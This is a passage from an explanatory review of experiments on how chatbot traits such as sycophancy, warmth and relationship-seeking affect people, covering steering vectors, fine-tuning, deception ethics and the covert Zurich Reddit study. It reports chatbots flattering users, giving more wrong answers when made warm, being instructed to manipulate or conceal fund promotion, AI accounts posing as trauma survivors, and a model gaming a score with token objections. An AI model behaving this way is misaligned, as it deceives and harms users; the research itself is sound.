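Testing every model on people would be very expensive. In the thirty-task study, each combination of model and instructions had about 2,500 conversations. To test the other 102 models on the same scale, Conlon and Schwardmann would have needed about 255,000 conversations, with some 38,000 people taking part for about an hour each. Their scan needed only 6,120 replies.

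Even an experiment of that size could not rank similar models. Under the baseline instructions, the effects of GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 differed by 0.06 SD, which could be due to chance. The difference would have had to be about 0.1 SD to be statistically significant, or about 14 points on the first-reply score if each point corresponds to 0.007 SD.

It makes more sense for developers to score every model, which is cheap, and then test a few with low, medium and high scores on people. If the effects on people follow the scores, developers can work out how much the effect changes with each point and estimate the effects of the remaining models. If they do not, the developers need a different score. For manipulation, this might mean weighting each cue by how people respond when researchers vary it at random. For medical advice, researchers could make simulated patients leave out details as often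 as real people do, and then check whether the simulated patients make the same mistakes as real people.

Developers would also need to repeat the human tests from time to time, especially if they train their models to improve the score. For example, a model could learn to add a weak objection to every reply, which would make it look more balanced without changing what its users decide.

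## Changing one trait of a model, and what else changes with it

Researchers who study flattery often compare a chatbot with an altered version of the same chatbot. If people behave differently with the altered version, researchers can attribute the difference to flattery only if nothing else about the chatbot changed. But a language model's traits rarely change one at a time. A model instructed to praise the user may also leave out bad news or make more mistakes.

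Trait adjustment means deliberately making a model show more or less of one trait. Researchers can do it by instructing the model, by changing its internal activity while it runs, or by retraining it.

### Prompts, steering vectors and fine-tuning

A system prompt gives the model standing instructions before the conversation, and users usually don't see it. The experimenter writes a prompt for the ordinary chatbot, copies it, and adds a line to the copy asking for the trait. Conlon and Schwardmann made their more sycophantic chatbot this way. The method takes minutes and works on closed models, which outsiders can use but not inspect.

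Prompt wording gives only rough control, however. Nobody knows in advance how much more flattering "very supportive" will make a model than "supportive". *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) points out that a model's default behavior is often hard to override completely, and proposes a way to adjust the strength of a trait. The model scores each possible next word twice, once under an ordinary prompt and once under a prompt that asks for the trait, and the researcher amplifies the difference by a chosen amount.

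As a model processes text, each of its layers turns every word into a long list of numbers, called activations. A steering vector is a list of the same length that the experimenter adds to the activations. To make one for each trait, Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, wrote five prompts that called for the trait and five that called for neutral or opposite behavior, and combined each prompt with 20 questions. They ran these 200 combinations through Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with open internals, and averaged the activations for each set of prompts. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages.

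Suppose a layer had only two activations, which averaged (3, 1) when the prompt called for flattery and (1, 2) when it called for the opposite. The steering vector *v* would be (2, −1). The experimenter then picks a strength, λ, and replaces the activations *A* with

*A* + λ*v*

At λ = 0.5, this adds (1, −0.5) to the activations. A negative λ pushes the model away from flattery, and at λ = 0 the model is unchanged.

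Fine-tuning changes the model itself through further training. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) used it to make five models warmer. They collected real conversations between people and chatbots, rewrote the chatbots' replies in a warmer style while trying to keep the content the same, and trained the models on the result. Warmth rose steeply during the first two passes through the data and then leveled off, so the amount of training also gives only coarse control over warmth. One of the five was GPT-4o, a closed model that they could fine-tune because OpenAI offered fine-tuning as a service.

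An adjustment also has to last through the conversation, because participants may ask the chatbot to behave differently. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) simulated users who told the chatbot midway to talk like a close friend or to act more like a tool. On a ten-point scale of how much a chatbot seeks a relationship with the user, prompted chatbots shifted by 3.9 to 4.5 points, while a steered version of Llama shifted by less than 0.25. But they ran this test at steering strengths of +1.5 and −1.5, more extreme than any in their main trial, so milder steering may be easier to override.

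| Method | Control over strength | When users ask for a different style | Use on closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Coarse, through wording | Often gives way | Yes |
| Steering vector | Any number | Held firm at high strength | No, it needs access to the activations |
| Fine-tuning | Coarse, through the amount of training | Not part of this test | Only if the developer offers it |

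Kirk and colleagues also argue that steering gives finer control than prompts. Their steered model's score rose by 2.39 points per unit of λ, while equivalent changes in prompt wording raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by 1.83 points and GPT-4o's by 0.78. The steeper slope shows that steering covers a wider range, which is not quite the same as finer control. They also steered Llama but prompted the other two, so some of the difference may come from the models rather than the method.

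Steering can make a model's answers less coherent. In Bas and Novak's tests, steering produced slightly more of a group of harmful traits, including sycophancy and manipulation, than prompting did (71.3 compared with 69.4 out of 100). But across all their trials, steered answers averaged 49.3 for coherence and prompted ones about 88. Newer methods have narrowed this gap. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) compared steering with prompting at the same level of coherence. Its best method, which adjusts the steering strength for each activation, produced more of the intended traits than prompting did in all three models tested.

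### A month with a steered chatbot

Kirk and colleagues used steering to study relationship-seeking. A relationship-seeking chatbot jokes, simulates emotion, claims to have lived through things, and acts as if it were personally invested in the user. They trained their vector on thousands of pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and the other relationship-avoiding. For each pair, the training tries to raise the quantity

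*d* × [log(P<sub>*d*</sub>(seeking) / P(seeking)) − log(P<sub>*d*</sub>(avoiding) / P(avoiding))]

Here P is the probability that the unaltered model gives a reply, and P<sub>*d*</sub> is the probability after adding the vector (*d* = 1) or subtracting it (*d* = −1). If adding the vector doubles the probability of the seeking reply and halves that of the avoiding one, the quantity is log 2 − log ½, or about 1.39. If subtracting it has the reverse effect, the bracket is −1.39, and multiplying by *d* = −1 makes it 1.39 again. The training therefore favors a vector that shifts the model toward the seeking reply when added and toward the avoiding one when subtracted.

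The researchers trained 32 vectors and chose one for a middle layer of Llama-3.1-70B that strongly changed relationship-seeking with little loss of coherence. In a calibration study, 297 people rated conversations at different vector strengths (λ) on scales such as cold to warm and tool to friend, and separately rated how coherent and clear the chatbot was. Perceived relationship-seeking rose roughly linearly with λ, while coherence showed no significant trend. For the main trial, the researchers chose strengths of −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1.

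Without the calibration study, the trial's results would have been easy to misread. In Bas and Novak's tests, traits grew stronger at first as the steering strength increased, then faded as the answers became incoherent. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports that the pattern varies by trait. Deference rose smoothly until the model suddenly broke down, while eagerness to use tools got worse at medium strengths before the model switched to a new kind of behavior. If people like a chatbot less at λ = 1 than at λ = 0.5, that could be because it has become less friendly or less coherent. The calibration study makes both explanations unlikely.

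The main trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults, and 1,996 of them had at least one conversation, with about 400 people at each strength. They talked to their chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed personal and emotional topics and half discussed UK policy. Participants earned £12 an hour plus bonuses for completing weeks, so their pay did not depend on their opinion of the chatbot.

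The table compares the average of the two relationship-seeking strengths with the average of the two relationship-avoiding ones.

| Outcome, from 0 to 100 | Seeking minus avoiding |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | +10.3 |
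| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in the future | +5.8 |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 |

The chatbot's style had no detectable effect on participants' emotional or social health.

Engagement, attachment, seeing the chatbot as a friend and interest in future companionship all peaked at about λ = +0.5 and were lower at +1. A study with only two doses could miss this peak. If engagement were 60 at λ = 0, 65 at +0.5 and 61 at +1, a researcher who compared only the unaltered chatbot with the strongest one would find a difference of one point and conclude that relationship-seeking hardly matters. Kirk and colleagues tested five doses, but none between 0 and +0.5 or between +0.5 and +1, so they could locate the peak only roughly.

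To find where commercial models fall on this curve, Kirk and colleagues sent 100 test prompts to 100 models released from 2023 to 2025. GPT-4.1 scored their replies, and the steered Llama's replies at each strength, for relationship-seeking on a ten-point scale. The median model released in 2025 scored about the same as Llama at λ = 0.28 (95% interval 0.22 to 0.39), and scores had been rising by about one point a year. They conclude that current models are close to the level of relationship-seeking with the greatest impact.

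That conclusion depends on the fitted curve, since nobody in the trial used a chatbot at 0.28. Models with the same score can also differ in other ways. A leading commercial model knows more than Llama-3.1-70B, for example, so people might rely on it more even if it were equally friendly. The estimate is also a year old, and models released in 2026 may score differently.

### Saying goodbye at a cost

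Most of the outcomes were self-reports, so Kirk and colleagues added a test of behavior. At the end of the trial, participants learned that the servers would shut down. They could finish immediately or stay to say goodbye to their chatbot. They were paid the same either way, so each extra minute was unpaid time, worth 20 pence at the study's hourly rate.

About 44% said goodbye. Their sadness at the conversations ending averaged 65.6 out of 100, compared with 35.9 among those who left instead. This suggests that the self-reports reflect feelings people will act on.

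The goodbyes are weaker evidence that a relationship-seeking style causes attachment. They were most common with moderately relationship-seeking chatbots, which fits the self-reports. But they were also fairly common at λ = −1, and the averages for seeking and avoiding chatbots did not differ significantly. Of those who said goodbye at λ = −1, 15.8% felt more negative toward the chatbot afterward, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other strengths. Perhaps some of them stayed out of politeness or curiosity and got a cold reply.

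Researchers could measure attachment more precisely by offering people different sums to skip the goodbye and counting how many accept each sum. The trial also included a more conventional paid choice, in which participants discussed donating part of a £5 bonus to charity, but Kirk and colleagues left those results for a separate paper.

### Traits that come in bundles

Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic chatbot stated fewer facts than the baseline one and, in tasks with a correct answer, gave that answer less often. Comparing the two chatbots therefore can't show how much of the 0.18 SD difference between their effects came from validation and how much from missing information. Validation could account for 0.10 SD and the missing information for 0.08, for example, or the missing information could account for nearly all of it.

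Ibrahim and colleagues found a similar problem when they made models warmer. The warmer models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals on questions about medicine, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. When the user stated a false belief, the gap grew to 11 points.

Ibrahim and colleagues also tested whether something other than warmth caused the errors. The warm models wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length reduced the gap in error rates only to 7.0 points. Nearly all the warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. When the researchers fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, the change in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, so fine-tuning in general doesn't explain the errors. An earlier version of the study, *Training language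 models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), reports that asking for warmth in a system prompt also increased errors, though the increase was smaller and less consistent.

If people made worse medical decisions after talking to one of these warm models, we would not know whether the warmth had made them less critical or the model had given them more wrong answers.

Steering vectors also change more than one trait at a time. Kirk and colleagues ran their steered model through 12 benchmarks, and most scores stayed within 2% to 5% of the unaltered model's over the range they used in the trial. Sycophancy was the exception, rising from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = +1.5. The more relationship-seeking chatbots were therefore probably more sycophantic as well, and either trait could have made participants feel understood.

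*PERSONA* (2026) measures one such side effect. Steering a model to be nervous raised its nervousness score by 83.8 points and its carelessness score by 15.4. The paper takes this 18% ratio as a sign that steering is well targeted. In an experiment on people, whether steering is targeted enough depends on how strongly they react to each trait. If a point of carelessness affected users six times as much as a point of nervousness, the side effect would influence them slightly more than the intended change.

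### Information equivalence

Survey researchers faced this problem long before chatbots. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) examines experiments that describe an imaginary situation and change one detail. For example, participants read about a country developing nuclear weapons, described as either a democracy or not. Researchers want to know whether people are less willing to attack a democracy, but readers told that the country is a democracy may also picture a rich European ally of the United States.

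Information equivalence is the requirement that changing the detail leaves people's beliefs about everything else alone. If *Z* is the version of the text and *B* is a participant's beliefs about the background, the condition is

*B*(*Z* = 1) = *B*(*Z* = 0)

for every participant. If this fails, random assignment still shows the effect of the text, but not the effect of believing that the country is a democracy.

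Dafoe and colleagues recommend placebo tests, which are questions about features that should be the same in both versions. They gave this scenario to 3,080 Americans and asked about ten background features, such as the country's wealth, main religion and trade with the United States. In the simplest version of the text, the word "democracy" changed the average answer on all ten.

With chatbots, the condition can fail in two ways. The altered model may actually behave differently in other respects, such as stating fewer facts. Users may also draw false conclusions from the trait. Kirk and colleagues' trial happened to include a placebo test of the second problem. Some of its chatbots had no memory of earlier conversations, regardless of their style. Yet people who used one of these chatbots rated it as more personalized if it was relationship-seeking, by 13.2 points out of 100.

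Dafoe and colleagues tried three ways to keep readers of their nuclear scenario from assuming that a democracy also differs from other countries in unrelated ways. Asking readers to think about the situation in the abstract did not help. Stating the country's trade, alliances and military strength made beliefs about those features and closely related ones more similar between versions of the scenario, but not beliefs about its religion or wealth. The most successful method was a story in which chance decides whether the country is a democracy, which gives readers little reason to imagine two different kinds of country. In the story, a gunman shoots the president of a fragile democracy. In one version the president dies and the army takes over, and in the other the president survives and the country remains a democracy.

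Researchers could adapt the last two remedies to chatbots. If every participant received the same sheet of facts before the conversation, differences in how many facts the chatbot mentions would matter less, though the tone and length of its replies could still vary. Researchers could also tell participants that a computer had picked the chatbot's style at random, so that they would no longer take friendliness as a sign of a good memory or more knowledge. Telling them this would not restore facts the model left out, and it might make them notice style more than they usually would.

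An experiment that changes several traits at once can still be useful. A regulator who wants to know what will happen if a company releases a warmer model needs the total effect, including the effect of the extra errors. The experiment can measure this if its model bundles the same traits as the company's. Deciding what to fix requires separating the traits. If the errors cause the harm, the company can keep the warmth and improve accuracy.

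### Uneven doses and unusual models

The same system prompt can have different effects in different models. Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic prompt kept choices from converging when the model was GPT-5.2 but not when it was GPT-4o, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. The prompt may have made GPT-5.2 more sycophantic than GPT-4o, or the same amount of sycophancy may be more persuasive coming from a newer model. Researchers therefore need to measure the trait in each model rather than assume that the same prompt produces the same amount of it. Other settings may matter less. When Conlon and Schwardmann had three models reason as little or as much as possible before answering, the share of supporting arguments changed by only a few percentage points.

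Changing a trait by a large amount may also produce a model unlike any real product. The more sycophantic chatbot in the thirty-task study scored higher on sycophancy than every commercial model tested, so its results are a useful warning of what more sycophancy could do, but they don't describe what users experience now.

Cheng and colleagues compared two opposite extremes, so their results don't show the effect of an ordinary chatbot. Kirk and colleagues' main figures have the same limitation. Suppose people rated the avoiding chatbots 55 for engagement, the unaltered one 62 and the seeking ones 63. The reported difference would be 8 points, but 7 of them would come from making the chatbot cold. Kirk and colleagues included the unaltered model when they fitted their curves, but left it out of the main comparison because users could easily change its style through conversation.

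People may also react to a trait because it surprises them, in which case the effect should fade as they get used to it. Conlon and Schwardmann's model of advice implies this for unexpected flattery. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the relationship-seeking chatbots' lead in engagement shrank from 11 points in the first conversation to 4 in the twentieth, so part of their appeal was probably novelty. Sadness at parting did not fade in the same way. A longer trial helps show which effects last. A cheaper approach would be to warn a random half of participants that the chatbot tends to agree with people, and see whether the warning reduces the chatbot's influence.

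### Checking the dose with human raters

A manipulation check tests whether an adjustment changed the trait it was meant to change. For sycophancy, researchers can use *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, which its developers tested on 877 people. Raters read a conversation and score their agreement with eight statements about the chatbot from 1 to 5. Three statements measure uncritical agreement, such as whether the chatbot supported the user's viewpoint. Three measure obsequiousness, such as excessive flattery, and two measure excitement about the conversation.

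In one test, chatbots told to flatter averaged 4.09, and those told to challenge the user averaged 2.70. A second test with new raters and conversations gave averages of 3.94 and 2.92. The scale can clearly distinguish these extremes, but most experiments need to detect smaller differences, such as the 0.7 points out of nine between people's flattery ratings of Conlon and Schwardmann's two chatbots.

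The overall score can hide important differences between chatbots. For example, a chatbot that scores 3 for agreement, 3.5 for obsequiousness and 2.5 for excitement averages 3.06 over the eight statements, and so does one that scores 3, 2.5 and 4. Raters tended to trust chatbots less if they seemed obsequious and more if they seemed excited, so people would probably respond differently to these two. Researchers should therefore report the three parts separately.

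Raters also saw the more sycophantic chatbots as more empathetic, with correlations of 0.32 and 0.24 in the two tests. An experimenter who makes a chatbot more flattering may well also make it seem more empathetic, and can check by asking raters about both traits.

Language models can fill in the scale much more cheaply, and all three models in a further test correctly rated the flattering chatbots higher. But they exaggerated the difference between the two kinds of chatbot, putting it at 2.0 to 2.4 points, while people put it at 1.0 to 1.4. Automated raters may be enough to confirm that a prompt worked, but researchers need human raters to measure how large a difference people perceived.

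### What to compare the altered chatbot with

Even when an experiment measures the change in a trait well, it needs the right comparison groups. Conlon and Schwardmann included one group with the unaltered model and another with no chatbot, so they could tell that the extra sycophancy canceled the usual convergence without making people more extreme than they would have been alone.

But their experiment had only one altered dose, so it can't show whether the effect of sycophancy is linear or follows a curve like the one for relationship-seeking. One or two intermediate prompts would help, especially if researchers first scored them on the same scale as commercial models and chose doses within those models' range.

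Kirk and colleagues compared different doses but had no group that went without AI for the whole month. The closest substitute was a separate study of 1,506 people who had a single conversation, and the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two studies. Their trial therefore gives good evidence that a chatbot's style did little to change people's health over four weeks, but much weaker evidence about whether talking to any of these chatbots for a month helped or harmed them.

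## The ethics of paying, deceiving and exposing participants

Researchers who alter a chatbot usually can't tell participants how they altered it, because people who expect flattery or bad advice may respond to it differently. They have to decide how much to conceal and how much harm to risk. If participants' pay depends on their choices, researchers also need them to believe what they're told about the money.

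### Why economists avoid deception

Psychologists have long deceived participants when they consider a study important and see no other way to run it. Most economists refuse to, and the journal *Experimental Economics* does not consider papers that use deception. Vernon Smith, who helped establish this rule, later wrote that his real reason was that deception is immoral. Gneezy also describes a practical reason for the rule, since payment can only motivate people who believe they will get it. The psychologist Sidney Siegel, whose work inspired Smith, had warned that college students were so used to hoaxes that they might not believe an experimenter who promised to pay them.

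Suspicion can distort a paid choice in either direction. In a dictator game, someone who gives away $1 normally loses $1 so that another person gains. If they suspect the other person doesn't exist, they have less reason to give. If they suspect the experimenter will pay them the full amount whatever they choose, they can look generous for free. A researcher who doesn't know how many participants hold each suspicion can't correct the average gift for these effects.

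A lie that benefits one research team can also make participants doubt every team that recruits them later. Gneezy considers this the strongest argument against deception, though the evidence is mixed. Jamison, Karlan and Schechter deceived some participants, told them afterward and invited them to another study. Deceived participants were less likely to come back than the others, and some of those who did behaved differently. In a similar experiment, Barrera and Simpson found that deception changed what participants believed about researchers' use of deception, but not how they behaved later.

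Charness, Samek and van de Ven surveyed 445 students who had taken part in economics experiments. Three quarters said they would take part at least as often after learning that a researcher had deceived them. These are self-reports, so the lower turnout that Jamison and colleagues observed deserves more weight. But economists may have less trust to lose than they assume, because 73% of the students did not know that their laboratory banned deception, and many thought deception was common.

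### False statements and withheld information

Economists object much more to false statements than to withheld information. Gneezy illustrates the difference with a 58-year-old man who lies to a stranger by saying that his age is closer to 40 than to 50. If he instead says that it is closer to 50 than to 40, the statement is true, but the stranger may conclude that he is in his late forties. Most economists tolerate some misleading truths like this, and they generally don't consider it deception to withhold a study's hypothesis or its other treatments.

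Charness, Samek and van de Ven also surveyed 788 researchers, about half of the world's experimental economists. In the USC Schaeffer Center's *To Deceive or Not to Deceive*, Samek gives two examples of unclear cases: announcing 10 questions and then asking 20, and calling an outcome "random" when its probability is 25% or 75%. For several borderline practices in the survey, about half of the researchers considered the practice mostly appropriate if there was no other good way to answer the research question.

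Conlon and Schwardmann stayed close to the strict rule. Participants knew that chatbots might differ in style, but not that some were more sycophantic. The researchers say they told participants the truth about the bonus for engaged conversation, and they carried out the choices they had promised to. Some tasks needed a second person, so they gave 11% of participants a surprise eleventh task, much like the survey's extra questions. For example, some of these people competed in a transcription contest so that other participants' decisions about sharing the prize would determine real payments.

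In Project Deal, Anthropic says it ran a parallel experiment "in secret". Its employees learned only at the end that some of their agents had used a weaker model. Anthropic kept its promise about the goods and the money, so it concealed the experiment but did not make a false statement about the stakes. The concealment also did little harm, because every agent in the real market used the stronger model. That decision protected employees from bad deals, but it also kept the comparison between models hypothetical.

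Caprini and colleagues planned to show participants examples of AI-generated answers and tell them only at the end that the researchers had prepared the answers in advance. An AI did write the explanations, but a random draw decided whether each answer agreed with the participant. Their description of the answers is closer to the 58-year-old's second statement than to his first.

How the rule applies is less clear when the chatbot misleads people. If a human adviser on commission misleads an investor, one participant has deceived another and the experimenter has not lied. But Greubel and colleagues wrote their chatbot's instructions, including one never to admit that it was promoting a fund. Economists can still argue that the rule covers only what researchers say themselves, above all about payment, and the investors' earnings did depend on the fund they chose. That argument is weaker if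 participants assume that the researchers vouch for the chatbot.

### Stakes that nobody carries out

Akbulut and colleagues deceived participants about the stakes. In the policy experiments, they led participants to believe that local civic groups were partners in the study, then invited them to donate part of a bonus of about $3 to a group that lobbied for their side. The groups did not exist, and the researchers prohibited participants from leaving the browser window so that they couldn't look the groups up. In the finance experiments, participants thought they were testing an investment platform and could stake an extra bonus on a replay of past market data, but the replay never ran. In the health experiments, they could give up between 20% and 100% of their bonus for a three- to seven-day supply of a supplement that did not exist. Afterward, participants watched a video, read an explanation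 and had to complete a quiz about it.

These stakes are ostensible, meaning participants believe they are real but researchers do not carry them out. They let researchers offer realistic choices while limiting the harm from bad advice. A model instructed to manipulate people might have persuaded someone to take a real supplement that made them ill. If the lobbying groups had been real, the model would have raised money for political campaigns, which affect people who never agreed to take part. Invented options also keep participants' opinions of a familiar charity or fund from influencing the results.

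Participants who pay for something imaginary lose money only if the researchers keep the payment. Within a single study, this may not affect behavior, because a person who expects to lose $1 has the same reason to think carefully whether or not the researchers later return it. Stakes that aren't real can therefore provide better evidence than a hypothetical choice, but only if participants believe they are real.

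A pushy chatbot might make participants doubt that the charity is real. Suppose 10% of people who read information cards suspect that the charity is fake, compared with 25% of those who talk to the chatbot. If suspicious people never donate and half of the others do, 45% of the card readers donate, compared with 37.5% of the chatbot users. The chatbot appears to discourage giving, although it had no effect on anyone who believed the charity was real. Researchers can check for this problem by asking participants about their suspicions before revealing the truth.

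When researchers admit a deception in the debriefing, participants also learn to distrust the next study. Akbulut and colleagues recruited 10,101 people through crowd-work platforms, where many other researchers find their participants, and then had to make sure these people understood what the researchers had made up. The false stakes benefited one study, but they may make participants less likely to believe what other researchers tell them.

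The economist David Cooper proposed four conditions for allowing deception. It must do no more harm than an ordinary economics experiment, the study must be prohibitively difficult without it, the researchers must debrief participants, and the results must be valuable enough to justify the deception. There is a good case that the DeepMind study meets the first, third and fourth conditions. The case that it meets the second is also good for the supplements but weaker for the investments, because researchers can tie payments to real investments. Conlon and Schwardmann, for example, promised participants an amount based on what a real fund would be worth a year later.

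Researchers can also use invented options without lying about them. Gneezy describes an experiment in which Eckel and Wilson told people they would play against both real and simulated partners, and that only games with real partners would pay. Similarly, researchers could list several charities, say that some are invented, and carry out only the donations to real ones. Participants who can't tell which are real have a reason to take every choice seriously.

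### Consent to bad advice

Participants can agree to an experiment without knowing which treatment they will receive. A consent form might say that some chatbots in the study give one-sided or mistaken advice. Everyone reads the same warning, so the groups remain comparable. But the warning may make participants more cautious than ordinary users, and the measured effect may then be too small.

In the dominated-fund experiment, bad advice cost people real money, but the average loss was under nine pence even for the contributions that lost most. Each investor had an even chance of getting good advice, so the neutral chatbot lowered correct choices by only about 2.9 percentage points on average. Before the random draw, an investor in the chatbot group could therefore expect to lose about a quarter of a penny at most.

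Greubel and colleagues could have made up even these losses cheaply. About 600 investors talked to a chatbot that promoted the worse fund, and about 65% of them chose it. Compensating them at nine pence each would have cost roughly £35. But even a surprise payment could lead later participants to expect compensation, which would give them less reason to choose carefully.

### Safeguards in a month-long trial

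Researchers can't easily compensate people for an unwanted attachment. In the steering-vector trial, Kirk and colleagues assigned some people to relationship-seeking chatbots. The UK AI Security Institute and an ethics committee at the University of Oxford approved the research, and all participants gave informed consent. Every conversation included a "Report Harm" button that ended the session and alerted the researchers. Participants received educational material each week, and at the end the researchers explained the trial's purpose and provided resources on relationships with AI. However, the bonuses for completing each week gave uneasy participants a reason to continue.

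Participants used the button only for technical problems, and 93.2% agreed that they had enjoyed the study. This is reassuring about distress during the conversations, but people are unlikely to press a button because they are slowly becoming attached. Kirk and colleagues looked for participants who liked their chatbot less over time but felt sadder when the week's conversations ended, which they consider a sign of dependency. They estimate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one additional person showed this pattern. That is roughly 35 additional people among the about 800 in the relationship-seeking groups. The estimate is uncertain, and the pattern is not a clinical diagnosis.

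A stopping rule would work better. Before a trial, researchers would set a level of distress at which a participant must stop, and a difference between groups at which the whole trial must stop. The weekly questionnaires in this trial collected the kind of data such a rule needs.

Researchers also have to correct false beliefs that their chatbots create. In a trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants who spent a month with a relationship-seeking chatbot were more inclined to believe that AI systems are really conscious than those in the relationship-avoiding groups, by 4.9 points out of 100. The trial measured this belief at the end, so the result doesn't show whether the researchers' closing explanation changed anyone's mind.

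One-sided arguments can be harder to undo than a single false claim. In the DeepMind policy experiments, 495 people switched sides on a real political question after talking to the model. Telling participants that a charity was fake does not give them the arguments the model left out. Akbulut and colleagues had written six cards for each side of every policy, so researchers who use this design could show participants the six opposing cards during the debriefing, then ask their opinions again to see whether the correction worked.

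### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich experimented on Reddit users without their consent. From late 2024 to early 2025, they ran AI accounts on Change My View, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. According to the forum's moderators, the accounts posted more than 1,700 comments without revealing that an AI had written them. Some posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counselor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, another model first guessed the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. The researchers' instructions to the AI stated, falsely, that the users had given informed consent.

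The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after collecting the data, and the moderators told the public in April 2025. The researchers argued that disclosure would have made the test unrealistic and that a person had checked each comment before it was posted. A university ethics committee had advised them to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the forum's rules, which banned undisclosed AI comments. This advice was not binding. After the public outcry, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and the team decided not to publish the results.

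The study was realistic in a way that paid experiments are not, because people were defending their own opinions in a place they had chosen. Economists accept some covert field experiments for similar reasons. In audit studies, for example, researchers pose as job applicants to detect discrimination, without the employers' consent. Gneezy asks why economists allow lies in those studies but not in others. One answer is that an audit takes little of an employer's time and can expose illegal conduct the employer would never admit.

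That justification does not apply to the Reddit experiment. Its users were not suspected of anything, and some thought a stranger was confiding a trauma to them. They could not withdraw from a study they did not know about. The researchers also had less intrusive options. As the moderators pointed out, OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, and other teams have studied persuasion with thousands of willing participants. Covert experiments can also damage trust outside research, because people on a public forum may start to suspect that anyone who disagrees with them is a machine.

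### Harms too serious to cause

Review boards do not let researchers inflict serious harm, even with consent and a good debriefing. Akbulut and colleagues contrast this limit with Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which bans certain AI systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. An experiment can't ethically cause such harm to demonstrate it, so the DeepMind study used small ostensible losses as a warning sign, partly because minor harm to many people could add up to a large harm to society.

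Experiments can still provide part of the evidence. Because the law also covers likely harm, regulators do not have to wait for victims. A paid choice can show that a manipulative technique leads people to worse decisions, and someone can then estimate what the same mistake would cost outside the experiment. Greubel and colleagues point out that small differences in annual fees compound. A fund that charges half a percentage point more each year leaves a person with about 14% less after 30 years, which is a serious loss from a pension. But the experiment doesn't show that people would accept bad advice about their pension as readily as about a few pence.

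Researchers can also raise the stakes by putting a promised gain at risk. A review board that would never let a participant lose $500 of savings to bad advice might let the advice reduce a $500 payment to $100, because the participant would still leave with more money than before. This works only for money, and researchers have no comparable way to test whether a chatbot causes a delusion, an untreated illness or a suicide. Boards also often exclude the people most at risk.

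Simulated users make more extreme tests possible. Akbulut and colleagues note that they could make the model more adversarial with simulated participants than was acceptable with real ones. Such tests can show what a model can write, but they don't measure how badly the model would hurt a real person.

Researchers can study harms that existing products may already be causing by making a model better instead of worse. They could recruit people who already use a companion chatbot, give a random half of them a less flattering version, and let the others keep the version they already use. If the first group became less distressed than the others over several months, that would be evidence that the ordinary version had been doing harm, at least compared with the alternative. The change could upset people who had grown attached to the old version, so the trial would still need a stopping rule.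 Researchers would also have to help anyone in danger, so they could observe the early stages of a serious harm but not let it continue.

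## From paid online samples to high-stakes use

Researchers may not put a participant's health or savings at serious risk, so to learn how AI advice affects patients or pension savers, they usually have to extrapolate from people who spent a few minutes on a decision worth a few dollars. This works only if the participants are real people rather than bots, they respond much as patients and savers would, and the effect doesn't fade or grow after the experiment ends. The result must also hold when people can choose whether to ask an AI, and when a doctor or spouse may influence the decision.

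### Who takes part

Conlon and Schwardmann recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Their sample resembled US adults in sex (51.5% women, compared with 51.0%) and race (61.6% non-Hispanic White, compared with 59.9%). But participants were about five years younger on average and much better educated, and 58.7% had a four-year degree, compared with 33.6% of US adults.

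The surplus of graduates matters only if graduates respond differently from people without degrees. The average effect in a population is the sum of each group's effect multiplied by its share. In an extreme case, graduates would have produced the whole convergence of 0.216 SD, and the chatbot would have had no effect on the gap among people without degrees. Dividing by graduates' share of the sample gives a convergence among graduates of 0.216 / 0.587 = 0.37 SD. Multiplying that by their share of US adults gives a national average of 0.336 × 0.37 = 0.12 SD. Correcting for education could therefore cut the result nearly in half, but could reverse it only if the chatbot widened the gap among people without degrees.

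The right correction for participants' experience with AI depends on which population the question is about. Frequent AI users converged more, and Prolific has many of them. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers and found that about 63% used ChatGPT at least weekly. A sample like this may exaggerate the effect on adults in general, but it may better represent the people who ask chatbots for advice.

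Economists compared participant pools before chatbots became popular. Snowberg and Yariv, in *Testing the Waters* (2021), gave the same paid tasks to nearly all the undergraduates at one US university, to a representative sample of Americans, and to workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an older site for paid online tasks. Average behavior differed between the groups, but correlations between behaviors were similar. The students' answers were the least noisy.

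Gupta, Rigotti and Wilson measured such noise in *The Experimenters' Dilemma* (2021), using games including one where the selfish choice was also best for everyone. Noise accounted for 14% of choices in a university laboratory, 19% on Prolific and 60% on Mechanical Turk. If 19% of participants click at random regardless of what a chatbot tells them, advice that raises the other participants' gifts by 20 cents will appear to raise gifts by only about 16 cents.

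Screening reduces noise but also changes the sample. Conlon and Schwardmann's attention and comprehension questions removed 13.6% of recruits before the first task. People who misread instructions may also misunderstand chatbots most often, and nobody screens them out of using chatbots outside the experiment.

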